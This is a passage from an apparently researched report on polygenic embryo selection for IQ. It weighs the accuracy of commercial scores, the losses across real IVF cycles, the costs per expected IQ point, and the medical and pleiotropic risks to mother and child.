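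In The Infinitesimal, Gusev points to a strange result from Young and colleagues (2022), who separated direct from indirect effects on cognitive ability in the Biobank and found a correlation of −0.59 between them. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a child's score when the child inherits them tend to lower it when only the parent has them. Young and colleagues suspected a bias from the way volunteers join the Biobank, but when they simulated a strong bias of this kind, with no true correlation between the effects, they got only −0.26. Several studies of other behavioural traits have found similar negative correlations. Gusev thinks some unknown source of confounding is distorting the results, and he doesn't conclude that the genes really work in opposite directions.

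This casts more doubt on explanations of why the scores work than on the sibling results. If a score's weights mix direct effects with opposing indirect ones, the score predicts differences between siblings less well than it could, and the measured *δ* already reflects that. However, the small loss in Herasight's data doesn't prove that indirect effects are small, since positive and negative ones could partly cancel.

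### Accuracy in other ancestry groups

Herasight's main figures apply to people of European ancestry. A GWAS often detects a variant that doesn't affect intelligence itself but is usually inherited with one that does. In another population the two may be inherited together less often, which makes the detected variant a weaker predictor. Some variants that affect intelligence in other populations are also too rare in Europeans for a European GWAS to detect.

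Herasight's researchers compared the score's population effect across ancestry groups in ABCD. The last column below assumes that accuracy within families falls in the same proportion, which they did not test.

| Ancestry group in ABCD | Children | Accuracy relative to Europeans | Expected gain, best of ten (own calculation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European | 5,673 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Hispanic | 1,985 | 89% | 6.5 |
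| South Asian | 42 | 88% | 6.4 |
| African American | 1,491 | 66% | 4.8 |
| East Asian | 136 | 59% | 4.3 |

The South Asian figure is almost worthless, because 42 children are too few to distinguish a large loss from none. The East Asian figure is also very uncertain, but the African American one is much more certain. African Americans have about 20 per cent European ancestry on average, so the loss should be greater in people of wholly African descent. Moore and colleagues (2025) found that similar scores explained 28 per cent as much variance in Nigerians as in Europeans. If the same ratio held for Herasight's score, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall to about 3.9 points (own calculation).

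The researchers excluded children whose parents reported more than one ancestry, except Hispanic children. A couple with one European and one East Asian partner therefore has no direct estimate of how well the score would work for their embryos.

### Nucleus and the advertising decision

The claimed accuracy of Nucleus's newest intelligence score, announced in September 2026, is almost the same as that of Herasight's. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's white paper reports that the score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in true cognitive ability between siblings, after a correction for reliability (*r* = 0.44). The white paper gives a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, and 10.8 points for five embryos. The gain over an average embryo is half of each difference, or about 7 and 5 points, and both figures agree with the formula.

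Nucleus and Herasight reported the same accuracy, but both tested their scores on siblings in the UK Biobank, using the same reasoning test. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent tests would give, because any peculiarity of that sample or reasoning test would affect both results. Nucleus says it used about 40,000 siblings. Herasight found complete results on the test for only 4,642 pairs in the same database, so many of the 40,000 may have been used only to validate scores for other traits.

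In public, Nucleus emphasized the larger number. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that the model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", which is the difference between the best and worst embryos. MeteoWeb reports that the calculator on Nucleus's website also shows the difference between best and worst, for batches of two to ten embryos.

The advertising watchdog's decision came a week before this announcement, so it concerned the company's earlier claims and evidence. The watchdog is the National Advertising Division of BBB National Programs, through which American industry regulates its own advertising. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the division found Nucleus had overstated its accuracy in predicting disease risk, height, eye colour and IQ. According to Freedom Bunker, the division concluded that Nucleus's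 evidence did not show that the company could accurately identify the most intelligent embryo in a batch. When Nucleus announced its appeal, it said the division's conclusions "cannot be reconciled".

Even if everything in the new white paper is correct, the watchdog's point about the smartest embryo stands. With an *r* of 0.44 and a correlation of 0.5 between siblings' IQs, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would become the most intelligent of the ten possible children only about one time in four (own calculation), compared with one time in ten for an embryo picked at random. With two embryos, the score would pick the more intelligent one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random. A company using such a score can honestly advertise an average gain, but not promise to find the smartest embryo.

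Diana Chavkin, a fertility specialist whose clinic offers the Nucleus test, was more careful than the advertisements. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, she stressed that screening does not guarantee a prediction will come true.

### How much more accurate could the scores become?

The heritability of intelligence limits how accurate a genetic score can be, and estimates of heritability vary widely by method. The table shows the gain from selecting among ten embryos if a score captured all the heritability each method detects and all of it were direct genetic effect.

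| Method | Share of variance | Gain, best of ten (own calculation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common variants, within families (Gusev's ceiling) | 14% | 6.1 |
| Common variants, unrelated people, Biobank test | about 23% | 7.8 |
| The same, corrected for test error | about 35% | 9.7 |
| Common and rare variants, whole genomes | 33–40% | 9.4–10.3 |
| Twins and siblings in ABCD | 64% | 13.1 |

Herasight's researchers cite the whole-genome figures from Wainschtein and colleagues (2025). Most GWAS cover only variants that many people carry. Sequencing the whole genome also reveals rare variants, so researchers can estimate how much of the variance both kinds explain together, without knowing the effect of any single variant.

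Twin studies infer heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half. Their estimates are much higher than estimates from DNA, a gap known as missing heritability. Herasight's researchers attribute much of the gap to short, unreliable tests and expect rare variants to explain more of it. They think the twin estimates are roughly right and that better data will close most of the gap.

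Others suspect that the twin estimates are too high, which could happen if identical twins grow up in more similar circumstances than fraternal twins do. Gusev quotes work by Young and colleagues (2023) in which twin-based figures for height and education led to implausible results, including a heritability above 100 per cent for education. Young and colleagues listed overestimation by twin studies and confounding in the GWAS data as plausible explanations.

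If the whole-genome estimates are right, a perfect score would add about 10 points with ten embryos, well above Gusev's ceiling of 6. But these estimates could also include some population structure, assortative mating or indirect effects, which would make the possible gain within families smaller. Applying the Biobank's 88 per cent to them would reduce it to between 8.2 and 9.0 points (own calculation).

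Rare variants are also hard to use because researchers need data from many carriers to assign each variant a weight. Karavani and colleagues estimated that a height score based on whole genomes would need data from 10 to 100 million people to approach its maximum accuracy. A DNA test can therefore detect many rare variants in an embryo long before researchers know which of them raise or lower its expected IQ.

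### Testing the predictions on selected children

All these figures come from people who were not selected as embryos. Whether such results apply to embryos is still largely untested, even for diseases. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined breast cancer scores in families and in embryos from couples already testing for serious inherited conditions. It compared the embryo that would be chosen by score with the one that would be chosen by ordinary quality grading. The two were typically only 10 to 12 points apart in score ranking, and the effect of that difference on a child's health is unknown.

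Nobody has yet followed a child selected for intelligence to an adult IQ test. The first children selected with the commercial estimates will reach the age of the ABCD participants in about 2036 and adulthood in about 2044. Researchers would need about 140 selected children and 140 comparable children born without selection to detect a difference of five IQ points reliably (own calculation). Comparable children would be hard to find, because parents who pay for IQ estimates are probably richer and better educated than most other IVF patients. Researchers could avoid this problem by checking whether the IQs of siblings from the same batch of embryos differ by as much as the company predicted.

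## How much of the gain survives a real IVF cycle?

With the best current scores, the top embryo of five has an expected IQ 5.5 points above the batch average, provided that all five have normal chromosomes and would each become a child. If each transfer has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a birth, the expected gain falls to about 3.7 points. If the couple start with five embryos whose chromosomes nobody has checked yet, it falls to about 2.0 points for a woman under 35, and many couples never have five embryos to test. (Gains in IQ points below use Herasight's corrected *r* of 0.448 and are own calculations unless a source is named.)

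### From eggs to usable embryos

The table shows the losses by the woman's age. Most of the data come from the Canadian Fertility and Andrology Society's (CFAS) *CARTR Plus Annual Report 2025* (2025), which collects results from Canada's IVF clinics. The egg and embryo counts are medians per retrieval in 2024, for women using their own eggs. "Usable" embryos are those that a clinic froze or transferred. The share with normal chromosomes comes from Irani and colleagues' study of 12,298 embryos, as cited in *Why have four decades of research into decreased ovarian reserve (DOR) failed*.

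| Woman's age | Eggs | Fertilised | Usable embryos (middle half of retrievals) | Share of embryos with normal chromosomes | Births per transfer after chromosome testing, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 35 | 14 | 8 | 4 (2–7) | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| 35–37 | 11 | 6 | 3 (1–6) | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| 38–40 | 9 | 5 | 2 (1–4) | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| 41–42 | 7 | 4 | 2 (1–3) | 18.2% | 31.7% |
| 43 and over | 5 | 3 | 1 (0–2) | 8.5% | 31.0% |

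About a quarter of the eggs are immature. When embryologists inject sperm into the mature ones, about 73 per cent fertilise normally, and about 53 per cent of all fertilised eggs become usable embryos. Older women get fewer normal embryos mainly because they produce fewer eggs and more of their embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes. If an embryo tests as chromosomally normal, its chance of becoming a child hardly depends on the woman's age until she is past 40.

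At least half of the Canadian retrievals from women under 35 gave four usable embryos or fewer, and at least three quarters gave seven or fewer. Among women aged 38 to 40, at most a quarter of retrievals gave five or more. These counts include any embryos with abnormal chromosomes.

In Chinese data, few embryos remain after chromosome testing. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* counted embryos in 4,382 cycles with this testing. Only 28 per cent had five or more blastocysts, and a similar share had three or more embryos that the clinic could transfer. Huang, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Embryo ploidy outcomes of PGT-M+PGT-A compared with PGT-A alone*, found an average of 1.8 chromosomally normal embryos per cycle among 7,635 such cycles. Ten normal embryos from one retrieval must therefore be rare, and most couples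 who want that many would need several retrievals.

An expected gain in IQ applies only if a couple has a child, and some couples have nothing to select from. *The reproductive potential of vitrified-warmed euploid embryos declines following repeated uterine transfers* followed 581 couples who planned chromosome testing, in a group with an average age of 33. Only 387 of them had a blastocyst to biopsy. In the United States, about 53 in 100 planned retrievals led to a live birth for women under 35, and about 4 in 100 for women over 42, according to a summary of the *National Summary Report 2023* (2025) from the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), an association of American clinics.

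### Failed transfers

If the top-ranked embryo fails, the couple transfer the second, then the third. Suppose they have *n* normal embryos, and each has the same independent chance *p* of leading to a birth. The first child then comes from the embryo ranked *j* with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*j* − 1). If *e*(*j*, *n*) is that embryo's expected height above the batch average, in standard deviations, then

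expected gain = 15 × *r* × (1/√2) × Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*j* − 1) *e*(*j*, *n*) / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

where the sum runs over all ranks from 1 to *n*. The division at the end leaves out couples whose embryos all fail.

With five embryos, the values of *e* are 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16. At *p* = 0.6, the first embryo becomes the child 60 per cent of the time, the second 24 per cent, the third about 10 per cent, the fourth 4 per cent and the fifth under 2 per cent. The weighted average of *e* is 0.79 instead of 1.16, which reduces the expected gain from 5.5 points to 3.7.

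A simpler way to see the same loss is to count only those of the five embryos that would lead to a birth. By working down the ranking, the couple get the best of these. *PEStimate*, which models embryo screening for disease, therefore replaces the number of embryos with the number of potential births. It also proves that using the average number of potential births, when the actual number varies, overstates the reduction in disease risk. The same mistake inflates IQ gains, because each extra potential birth adds less than the one before. If each of five embryos has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a birth, there are three potential births on average. The best of exactly three would gain 4.0 points, but the average gain is 3.7 when the number varies.

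| Normal embryos | Gain if every embryo would lead to a birth | Gain at 60% per transfer | Gain at 40% per transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 4.6 |

A live birth rate of 60 per cent per transfer is realistic for good clinics and optimistic for others. *Recurrent implantation failure* cites a study by Pirtea and colleagues of 4,429 women, 92.6 per cent of whom had a live birth within three transfers of chromosomally normal embryos. A constant rate of 60 per cent would give 93.6 per cent after three transfers. A research digest from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, ASRM (2026), reports 55.8 per cent per transfer for patients over 35 using their own eggs. The Canadian average after chromosome testing was only 39.5 per cent, or 43 per cent if all pregnancies with no recorded outcome are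 counted as births (own calculation).

The formula can also include abnormal embryos, which the couple skip. For a woman under 35, an untested embryo has about a 55 per cent chance of being normal and, if normal, a 60 per cent chance of leading to a birth, or 33 per cent overall. Testing five embryos gives an expected gain of 2.0 points, and testing ten gives 4.0. The gain doubles in a real cycle, rather than rising by only a third as in the basic formula, because couples have so few potential births that each additional one still makes a large difference.

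With the median number of usable embryos, the expected gain is about 1.6 points for a woman under 35, 0.8 at 35 to 37 and 0.3 at 38 to 40. The gain is zero for a woman of 43 with one usable embryo, because she has no others to choose from.

A second child from the same batch gains less than the first, because the couple have already used the best embryo that worked. With five normal embryos and a 60 per cent chance of success per transfer, the second child's expected IQ is no higher than the batch average, and about one couple in eleven would run out of embryos before having two children. With ten normal embryos, the second child's expected gain is about 2.8 points. Parents who want to select both children need a larger batch or another retrieval. Losses rise with age, as the table shows, which is a reason to do that retrieval before the first pregnancy.

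### Reading DNA from a few cells

A biopsy provides so little DNA that it must be copied before testing, and copying errors can affect the ranking. Copying sometimes misses one of an embryo's two versions of a variant, an error called allele dropout, so an embryo with one copy appears to have none or two. If the measured scores of a couple's embryos correlate with their true scores at 0.95, the expected gain falls by 5 per cent. Some biopsies also give no usable result, as happened with 79 of the 1,641 embryos biopsied in the study of 581 couples.

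Herasight's ImputePGTA infers most of an embryo's genome from the parents' genomes instead of reading it directly. A routine chromosome test reads an embryo's genome at a depth of 0.002 to 0.004, so it misses at least 99.6 per cent of positions. A good adult genome has a depth of about 30.

After sequencing the parents, the laboratory works out which variants sit together on each copy of their chromosomes, which is called phasing. Software then compares the embryo's scattered reads with each parent's two copies. A single read is weak evidence, but many reads along one stretch that all fit the same copy show which one the embryo inherited. Where the match changes from one copy to the other, the parent's chromosomes swapped segments, which happens several dozen times per generation. The software fills in everything between these places from the parent's sequence.

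Phasing errors make the reconstruction less accurate because a mistaken switch between copies looks like a real swap. When Herasight phased the parents with ordinary short DNA reads, the correlation between reconstructed and true variants was 0.92 at places where siblings can differ. Adding long reads, which show directly that distant variants lie on the same copy, raised it to 0.96. Adding DNA from grandparents, available in one family, raised it to 0.99.

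The reconstructed scores were off by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, they would reduce the gain by about 4 per cent (own calculation). Herasight's theoretical estimate is a reduction of 5 to 10 per cent if the phasing is good, which would lower a gain of 3.7 points to between 3.3 and 3.5.

This would be a minor loss, but the evidence is thin. Herasight compared six embryos with the children they became, and four of those embryos had been through an older test that gives much denser data. The figure of 0.16 comes from only two embryos. Inference from the parents' genomes also can't reveal a mutation that neither parent carries.

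The method is attractive because it needs no special laboratory work on the embryo. Herasight says that about 60 per cent of American IVF cycles already include the chromosome test. In Canada, the share of frozen-embryo transfers with such a test rose from 21 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2024, according to CFAS, which nevertheless advises clinics against routine use of the test.

### Choosing on more than IQ

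In the podcast interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Warne and Anomaly discuss how Herasight's customers choose embryos. Jonathan Anomaly, the company's director of research and communications, says he doesn't know of any customer who selected on IQ alone. One customer, who was training to be a surgeon and had type 1 diabetes, passed over her embryo with the highest predicted IQ because it also had the highest predicted risk of the disease. Another couple wanted a girl, and one of their top embryos for IQ carried a BRCA variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer.

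Strict requirements like these greatly reduce the expected IQ gain. A couple who want a girl rule out about half their embryos. With five normal embryos and a 60 per cent chance of success per transfer, that reduces the expected gain from 3.7 points to 1.8. If one parent carries a BRCA variant and the couple also reject every embryo that inherited it, they lose half of the remaining embryos and the gain falls to 0.9 points.

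Parents can avoid strict cut-offs by combining traits in an index:

index = *v*₁*t*₁ + *v*₂*t*₂ + … + *vₘtₘ*

Each *t* is an embryo's predicted value for one trait, and each *v* is how much the parents care about one unit of that trait. Suppose they consider one percentage point of diabetes risk as bad as losing one IQ point. An embryo with a predicted advantage of 4 IQ points and a 6 per cent diabetes risk scores 4 − 6 = −2. One with a predicted advantage of 2 points and a 1 per cent risk scores 2 − 1 = 1, so they would transfer it first.

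The IQ gain from an index is the gain from selecting on IQ alone multiplied by the correlation between the index and the IQ score among the couple's embryos. If four unrelated traits contribute equally to the differences in the index, that correlation is 1/√4, or one half. The couple get half the possible gain in each of the four traits, including IQ, so the total benefit, by their own valuation, is twice what selecting on IQ alone would give. Gwern therefore considers selection on a single trait strictly inferior to selection on an index. His example combines IQ with height, body mass index, diabetes, ADHD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He also claims that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to be associated with lower disease risk. If so, the couple would give up less IQ than with unrelated traits.

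Embryo quality is harder to include in an index because it affects the chance of having a child at all. *A context-specific evaluation* found no significant correlation between embryos' quality grades and their breast cancer scores. If the same holds for IQ scores, a couple who follow the clinic's quality ranking get no IQ gain from the test, while following the IQ ranking instead may lower the chance that the first transfer succeeds.

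### What an IQ point costs

In 2016 Gwern combined most of these losses in a cost-benefit model. He took egg numbers from two groups of IVF patients and subtracted losses from chromosomal abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. With the polygenic scores available then, his model gave an expected gain of 0.39 IQ points for one group and 0.68 for the other.

The theoretical gain from ten embryos has risen from about 3 points in 2016 to 7.3, so current scores are about 2.4 times as accurate. If the clinical losses are unchanged, Gwern's two results become 0.9 and 1.7 points. These are close to the 0.8 to 1.6 points calculated above for women under 38 with the median number of embryos, although the two calculations use different patients.

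For couples already using IVF, Gwern counted only the extra cost of the test, $1,500 plus $200 per embryo. Selection lost an average of $358 at his lowest estimate of what an IQ point is worth in money, and made $6,230 at his highest. If the gain were 2.4 times as large at the same cost, selection would be profitable even at the lowest estimate. A loss of $358 on a cost of at least $1,500 implies a benefit of at least $1,142, and 2.4 times that is about $2,700.

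That result depends on Gwern's prices. The table below shows the cost per expected IQ point for a woman under 35 with five embryos to test, where the expected gain is 2.0 points. The first test price is roughly Gwern's cost for five embryos in today's money. The two higher test prices and the $20,000 IVF price are round figures for illustration.

| Price of the test | Cost per IQ point, couple already using IVF | Cost per IQ point, couple starting IVF for selection |
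| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,500 | $1,750 | $11,750 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 |

A couple already undergoing IVF can easily justify a cheap test if they value intelligence at all and trust the score. A fertile couple must also pay for IVF and accept its medical risks. About one in eight such couples would get no child from five tested embryos. They could then conceive naturally, but without any gain from selection.

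Fertile couples probably lose fewer embryos than infertile couples of the same age. Huang and colleagues compared IVF cycles with ordinary chromosome testing to cycles that also tested for an inherited disease, where the couples often have no fertility problem. After adjustment for the woman's age, the cycles with disease testing produced 18 per cent more normal embryos. *IVF success rates in individuals accessing preimplantation genetic testing for monogenic conditions* found that couples with a fertility problem were 48 per cent less likely to become pregnant from each transfer than couples without one. If the chance of a birth per transfer were 80 per cent instead of 60, the gain from five tested embryos would rise from 2.0 points to 2.8. The cost of IVF plus a $10,000 test would fall from $15,000 per point to about $11,000.

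## What are the risks to the child and the mother?

The largest known risks of embryo selection are the ordinary risks of IVF. Couples who need IVF anyway add little to these risks by selecting for intelligence, while fertile couples take on all of them for a gain of a few IQ points. Genetic side effects on the child look small, but some of the reassuring evidence compares people from different families rather than siblings. Nobody has data on how selected children fare psychologically.

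### The argument that the child could have been born anyway

Defenders of embryo selection point out that it does not change the embryo's DNA. The couple could have conceived a child with the same genome naturally, and the clinic might have transferred the same embryo without testing it. The child should therefore differ from its siblings only as much as siblings ordinarily do.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines a naturally conceived daughter who comes top of her school and gets into Harvard. He thinks her parents would not be dismayed to learn that high intelligence slightly raises her risk of anorexia. He sees no reason to feel differently about a daughter born from a selected embryo, because selection only picks from variation that already exists.

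He made an earlier version of the argument in *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor*, a reply to the biologist PZ Myers. Myers had compared a person optimised for intelligence to a car that is unsafe because its designer chose every part for speed. Evolutionary theory seems to support Myers. If a genetic variant raised intelligence without doing any harm, natural selection should have spread it to everyone long ago, so the variants that still differ between people ought to have drawbacks.

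Alexander replied that some of those drawbacks may have mattered only to our ancestors, for whom a brain that needed more energy was dangerous when food was short. Other differences may come from mildly harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed. He argued that, whatever the drawbacks are, a child selected to have an IQ of 150 should have the same ones, on average, as a child who has that IQ by chance. He described the post as speculation.

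The argument covers only the genome, not the risks from the hormones, the retrieval needle or the biopsy. It also relies on what we see in intelligent people, many of whom had good homes and schools, and those advantages could hide a harmful effect of the variants themselves. Alexander writes that he has never heard anyone seriously claim this, but sibling comparisons can test it.

Selection also replaces one possible child with another. If a selected child develops anorexia, choosing another embryo would not have spared her, because a different child would have been born. A genetic side effect therefore means the couple have a less healthy child than they might have had. An injury from biopsy is different, because the same embryo could have developed without it.

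### Ovarian stimulation and egg retrieval

The best-known danger to the mother is ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome (OHSS), a reaction to the hormone injections. The ovaries swell and fluid leaks from the blood vessels into the abdomen. Mild cases pass within days, but severe ones can cause blood clots and kidney failure.

British clinics must report every severe or critical case of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome (OHSS) to their regulator, HFEA, which recorded 68 cases in a year (*The fertility sector 2024/25*, 2025) and 53 the year before. British clinics carry out about 77,500 IVF cycles a year, so 68 cases is about 0.9 per 1,000 cycles (own calculation). The rate per egg retrieval must be higher, because some cycles only thaw and transfer a frozen embryo. *Minimising OHSS in women with PCOS* gives a US rate of about 1.5 hospital admissions per 1,000 cycles. *Clinical Features of Severe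 Ovarian Hyperstimulation Syndrome with Hydrothorax* gives a range of 1 to 20 severe cases per 1,000 cycles and puts deaths at one in 45,000 to 50,000.

Mild cases are more common. In *Effectiveness and safety of follitropin delta in routine clinical practice*, a study of one stimulation drug in the Nordic countries and Switzerland, 8 of 199 women developed OHSS, all mildly. Doctors had taken precautions with 58 of the 199. They usually cancelled an immediate transfer, and they often used a safer drug to trigger the final ripening of the eggs and then froze all the eggs or embryos. Couples who have embryos tested usually freeze them anyway.

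The women most at risk of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome (OHSS) are young or thin, or have ovaries that produce many eggs. A fertile woman in her twenties who wants as many embryos as possible fits this description well. A large batch of eggs makes selection more effective but also makes OHSS more likely.

IVF can also cause blood clots in the veins, in 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of cycles according to *Risk of Thrombosis in Women Undergoing In Vitro Fertilization*. The retrieval needle can cause bleeding or infection. *Hemoperitoneum presenting with the use of a topical hemostatic agent* gives a rate of 0.07 per cent for bleeding into the abdomen, but *Bladder hematoma* quotes 0.7 per cent for what appears to be the same set of retrievals. The lower figure is more believable, since the clinic that published *Bladder hematoma* had only three serious bleeds of any kind in about 2,700 retrievals.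 *Severe Hemoperitoneum After Oocyte Retrieval Due to Ovarian Hemorrhage* gives a range of 0.06 to 0.35 per cent for abdominal bleeding.

| Complication | Cases per 1,000 cycles or retrievals |
| --- | --- |
| Severe OHSS, or hospital admission for OHSS | About 1 to 1.5 in British and American data |
| Blood clot in a vein | 1 to 5 |
| Pelvic infection | 6 |
| Vaginal bleeding of more than 100 ml | 8 |
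| Bleeding into the abdomen | 0.6 to 3.5 |

A woman who already needs IVF faces these risks anyway, and selection adds to them only if she has another retrieval to get more embryos. A fertile woman would face them only because she chose selection. If 1,000 fertile women under 35 each had five embryos tested, their children would gain an average of about 2 IQ points. One or two of the women would go to hospital with OHSS and about six would get a pelvic infection (own calculation).

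Many people might accept these odds. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) cites a survey in which about a third of Americans would consider IVF specifically to use polygenic screening. It also quotes critics who call it "bad medicine" to put healthy, fertile patients through IVF for this purpose. The dispute is partly about the mother taking on medical risk when any gain in intelligence goes to the child.

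### Pregnancy, birth and biopsy

Because the biopsy removes cells that could have formed part of the placenta, researchers have studied whether it increases the risk of premature birth or of complications such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Most studies have found no increase, but most have been too small to rule one out.

*Cleavage-stage or blastocyst-stage embryo biopsy has no impact on growth and health* followed children to the age of two. After frozen transfers, 6.8 per cent of the 222 children whose embryos were biopsied at the blastocyst stage were born before 37 weeks, compared with 9.2 per cent of the 751 whose embryos were not biopsied. Neonatal units admitted 8.7 per cent of the biopsy group and 9.7 per cent of the other. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the odds of premature birth were the same, but the confidence interval ran from about half the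 odds to nearly double, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

But a much larger study, described in *Trophectoderm Biopsy*, compared 6,244 single babies from biopsied embryos with 10,002 from embryos without a biopsy and found 20 per cent higher odds of premature birth after biopsy. If the rate without biopsy is 9.2 per cent, this would raise it to 10.8 per cent, or about one extra premature birth for every 60 children (own calculation). Seven other studies found no difference, but together they included only 2,080 babies from biopsied embryos, a third as many as the large study.

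The results for the mother's pregnancy also conflict. *Trophectoderm biopsy is associated with adverse obstetric outcomes rather than neonatal outcomes* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 720 single-baby pregnancies, 223 of them after biopsy, and linked biopsy to complications in the mother but not to worse outcomes for the newborn. *Cumulative live birth following preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus conventional IVF/ICSI*, a study of women with repeated miscarriages, found high blood pressure disorders in 8.4 per cent of 166 deliveries after testing and 8.6 per cent of 117 without it. Its researchers warned that the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove safety. The study recorded only one birth defect among the tested embryos, too few to compare.

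Fertile couples also need to know how IVF compares with natural conception. *The clinical application and challenges of preimplantation genetic testing* cites research in which children from tested embryos were born prematurely more often than naturally conceived children. Cohn and colleagues list further risks that critics have raised, including low birth weight and heart defects, but give no absolute rates. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) cites studies suggesting that people born through IVF have good long-term health overall.

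Infertility itself can make a pregnancy riskier, so a simple comparison of IVF children with other children probably overstates the danger for fertile couples. Couples who use IVF to avoid passing on an inherited disease would make a better comparison, because most of them are fertile, but *Trophectoderm Biopsy* notes that many studies mix them with infertile patients. The danger from multiple births has mostly gone. Twins made up a large share of IVF births when doctors routinely transferred several embryos at once, but in Britain the multiple birth rate after IVF fell from about 28 per cent in the early 1990s to 3.4 per cent in 2023.

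The table shows how much of the physical risk selection adds for different couples.

| Source of risk | Couple already planning IVF with a chromosome test | Couple already planning IVF without a biopsy | Fertile couple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulation and egg retrieval | None, unless they add a retrieval | None, unless they add a retrieval | All of it |
| Growing and freezing embryos | None | Possibly the effect of freezing | All of it |
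| Biopsy | None | All of it | All of it |

Premature birth could also reduce the gain in IQ, because children born early score lower on average. Suppose IVF and biopsy together raised the rate of premature birth by 4 percentage points, and each premature birth lowered the child's IQ by 5 points. Both numbers are invented, but they would give an average loss of 0.2 points, a tenth of the 2-point gain.

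### Genes that affect more than one trait

Pleiotropy means that one genetic variant affects several traits, so selecting on one trait shifts the others. Researchers measure the overlap between two traits with a genetic correlation, which is 1 if the traits have the same genetic influences, 0 if their influences are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

In The Infinitesimal, Gusev lists several unwelcome genetic correlations. Education has a correlation of 0.30 with autism, 0.28 with bipolar disorder, 0.17 with anorexia and 0.10 with schizophrenia. IQ has a correlation of 0.21 with autism, 0.06 with anorexia and −0.25 with conscientiousness.

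Gusev simulated parents selecting on education from ten embryos and found that the child's risk of bipolar disorder would rise by a factor of about 1.4. If the usual risk is 1 per cent, that is four extra cases per 1,000 selected children. The same method can be applied to selection on IQ. If common variants explain 20 per cent of the variation in the risk of autism and anorexia, as Gusev assumed for bipolar disorder, the risk of autism would rise by a factor of about 1.3 and that of anorexia by a factor of 1.08. If 2 per cent of children are autistic and 1 per cent develop anorexia, there would be five or six extra cases of autism and about one of anorexia per 1,000 selected children (own calculation). These figures assume a perfect polygenic score, and today's scores would raise the risks less.

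The bipolar figure may not apply to selection for intelligence. People stay in education for many reasons besides ability, and Gusev gives no correlation between IQ and bipolar disorder. Herasight left educational attainment out of its intelligence score.

Short sight is another commonly suggested side effect, because well-educated people are more often short-sighted. Long hours of reading and study may explain much of that, in which case selection could raise the risk indirectly, by producing children who read and study more. The Infinitesimal gives no genetic correlation for short sight. Ishii cites a 2022 report that higher IQ causes a higher risk of Parkinson's disease, but doesn't give the size of the effect, so parents can't weigh it against the gain.

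Herasight's researchers looked for such side effects in the 2026 paper in which they validated the company's score. They tested the score against 20 psychological outcomes in up to 5,940 American children aged nine and ten. In the UK Biobank, they tested it against 19 diseases in up to 17,661 sets of siblings, and against several measures of wellbeing in a smaller group. Most associations were favourable. The numbers in the table are standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of genetic score.

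| Outcome | People with higher scores had | Tested within families? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychotic-like symptoms in childhood | Fewer (0.126) | No |
| ADHD symptoms in childhood | Fewer (0.116) | No |
| Autistic symptoms in childhood | Slightly fewer (0.039), possibly by chance | No |
| Self-rated health | Better health (0.069) | Yes |
| Satisfaction with friendships | Higher satisfaction (0.102) | Yes |
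| Neuroticism | Less (0.049) | Yes |
| Happiness and work satisfaction | No detectable difference | Yes |
| High blood pressure | Lower risk | Yes |
| Four other heart and metabolic diseases | Lower risk, possibly by chance | Yes |
| Immune diseases and cancers | Small or uncertain differences | Yes |
| Alzheimer's disease | No detectable difference | Yes |

None of the childhood results comes from a comparison of siblings, so family circumstances may explain part of them. Children of nine and ten are also too young for most cases of bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or anorexia to have appeared, and these are among the disorders that worry Gusev. The Alzheimer's result rests on only 461 cases, from a sample of people who were mostly still too young to develop the disease.

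The autism results seem to contradict each other. The genetic correlation between autism and IQ is positive, but children with higher scores had slightly fewer autistic symptoms. Genetic correlations usually come from people with a diagnosis, while Herasight's researchers used a questionnaire about the behaviour of ordinary children. Educated parents may also be more likely to seek a diagnosis. Neither result comes from a large study of siblings, which would be needed to settle the question.

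Comparing siblings may give smaller estimates of both the benefits and the harms. Gusev cites Howe and colleagues, who found that the genetic correlations of education with lower body weight and less smoking fell towards zero within families. He acknowledges that unwanted correlations could shrink too. He also cites Davies and colleagues (2019), who used genetic data to estimate how intelligence affects health and found no effect on mortality or cancer.

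### The dispute over unknown side effects

Gusev worries more broadly about effects that nobody has measured. He calls the extent of pleiotropy "essentially unpredictable" because researchers can't test every trait and don't know how heritable the shared influences are. Alexander again answers that parents are glad to have intelligent children despite any side effects. He adds that selecting for IQ should normally raise IQ more than any loosely related trait.

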